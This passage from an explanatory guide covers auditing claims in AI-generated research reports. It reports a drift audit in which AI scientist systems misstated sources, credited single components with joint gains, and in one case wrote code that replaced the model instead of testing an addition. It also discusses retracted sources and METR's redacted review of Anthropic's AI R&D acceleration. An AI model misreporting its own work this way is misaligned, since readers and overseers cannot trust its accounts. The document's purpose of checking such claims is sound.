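The team checked three kinds of link. The first connects earlier literature to the new idea, and breaks if, for example, the system presents a finding from special conditions as a general one. The second connects the idea to the code. In one case, XCIENTIST set out to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but its first program replaced the model, so the results did not test the addition. The third connects the experiment to the conclusion, and breaks if a system credits one component with an improvement measured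 only for all the components together.

A language model labelled each claim as supported, drifted (a confirmed mismatch) or unverifiable. The audit's main measure combines the two kinds of failure:

claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) ÷ all claims that need this kind of link

Across three research tasks and three kinds of link, XCIENTIST's rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%. It was lower than every competitor's in all nine comparisons. But the name of the measure is misleading, because most of the claims it counts had not drifted. Adding up the counts for all nine comparisons gives a clearer picture:

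| System | Claims checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Unverifiable claims later found to be mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 10 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 16 |

(A claim that needs more than one kind of link appears more than once in these totals.)

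In the first round, XCIENTIST had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches as EvoScientist. Its advantage was that auditors could usually find its records. The last column comes from a second round, in which GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence about the 198 unverifiable claims. It found support for 135 of them, so most had been right but badly documented. It also found 35 more mismatches that missing records had hidden, nearly all in systems other than XCIENTIST. In a packet, "unverifiable" should therefore never count as either a pass or proof of a mistake.

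People then reviewed 20 selected labels, kept 14, and moved the other six towards "supported". Five of those six claims had been unverifiable until the reviewers found run records or results that the automatic audit didn't have. The sixth had seemed not to match its source until they looked more closely at what it attributed to that source. Because the reviewers had more evidence than the model, the 70% agreement doesn't measure how often they would agree with it on the same material. It also can't give an error rate for the whole audit, because it comes from only 20 hand-picked cases.

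The team's double role matters most in the choice of records. XCIENTIST stores its sources, designs and results in a structure made for this kind of check, so the audit could link its idea documents directly to its experiments. The team had to convert whatever records were available for the other systems, some of which might have done better in an audit by their own builders. Wang and colleagues published the separate counts, so readers can see how much of the difference comes from missing records, and they acknowledge that each system was judged on different claims.

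A removal test can't help with an unverifiable claim, because there is no evidence to remove. The reviewer should return such claims to whoever produced the report and ask for the missing record. The reviewer's time is better spent on claims whose evidence is available.

### When someone retracts a source

If the journal retracts the falls trial after the report has passed every check, someone has to find every claim that depended on it. A map of the links between claims and sources lets them search for those claims instead of rereading the whole report. The software finds all links to the trial report and to sources derived from it, such as the press release, and lists the linked claims.

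Suppose the search finds seven claims linked to a retracted trial. Four have no other evidence, so the software withholds them. Two also have support from a second trial, and can stay if the validator still approves them with everything from the retracted trial removed. The seventh is "The trial reported an 18% drop". The retraction doesn't make that sentence false, but readers need to know about it, so a person should mention the retraction or delete the sentence.

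If the tester removed the whole trial and all its copies in an earlier test, the packet shows in advance which claims would fail if the trial were retracted. This is a good reason to run at least one removal test per source as well as one per claim. If half of a report's claims would fail if one source were removed, the report should have a warning on its first page.

The usual hash check won't detect a retraction. The software compares the link with a saved copy of the source, and that copy doesn't change when the journal posts a retraction notice on its website. Someone has to look up the status of each source regularly and record the date of the last check.

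The search can also find only what the map records, and a map built only from footnotes would miss every claim that inherits its citation from an earlier sentence. A retracted source may also have affected the report in other ways, such as by changing which studies the writer model looked for next. In Choudhary's knowledge graph, leaving out the retracted documents changed thousands of items, and the stored records were often wrong about which summaries would survive. For an important report, it is safer to have the writer model regenerate it without the retracted source and compare the two versions, allowing for the differences that appear between any two runs.

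The old entry should stay in the packet, so that a reader who acted on the falls claim in April can find out what the evidence was at the time and when it changed. PCAOB rules similarly bar auditors from deleting anything from a completed file, and require whoever adds something to give their name, the date and the reason.

### Evidence the public cannot see

Some evidence never reaches the reader. ICD 206 requires agencies to remove the sourcing from reports intended for the public and keep the full version on file, so only a few people can check the published claims. Medical records and company secrets raise the same problem.

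A prominent example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published on 5 November 2026 after having access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research.

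Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

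That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but the claim is still hard to check. For a public reader, the redactions have the same effect as a removal test. Without the key segments, a strict validator should return "not enough information" on whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast. It can still return "supported" for "METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast", because METR's statement is public. A report that relies on hidden evidence should attribute the estimate in this way.

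Giving an outside reviewer access is still much better than giving access to no one. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and decided that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was an internal survey about the use of AI models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material behind its assessment, including the survey questions, details of the follow-up with participants and five passages missing from the public report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

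The packet should include a statement of how much its redactions matter, which depends on what they cover. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The November assessment had much larger gaps, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It stated that the table, or an explanation elsewhere in the report, covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

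A packet can treat hidden segments in a similar way. The public version keeps an entry for each one, with a general description, the reason for withholding it, and the names of the people who have read the segment. It should also disclose any ties those people have to the organisation that holds the evidence. According to KSL, METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models. Someone with full access can run the removal tests on the complete evidence and publish the verdicts, which would show how much each claim depends on material the public can't read.

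The publisher can also release a hash of each hidden segment. If the segment later becomes public, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A short segment needs random characters added before it is hashed. Otherwise a reader could discover the text by trying "Falls went from 50 to 40", "Falls went from 50 to 41" and so on until a hash matched.
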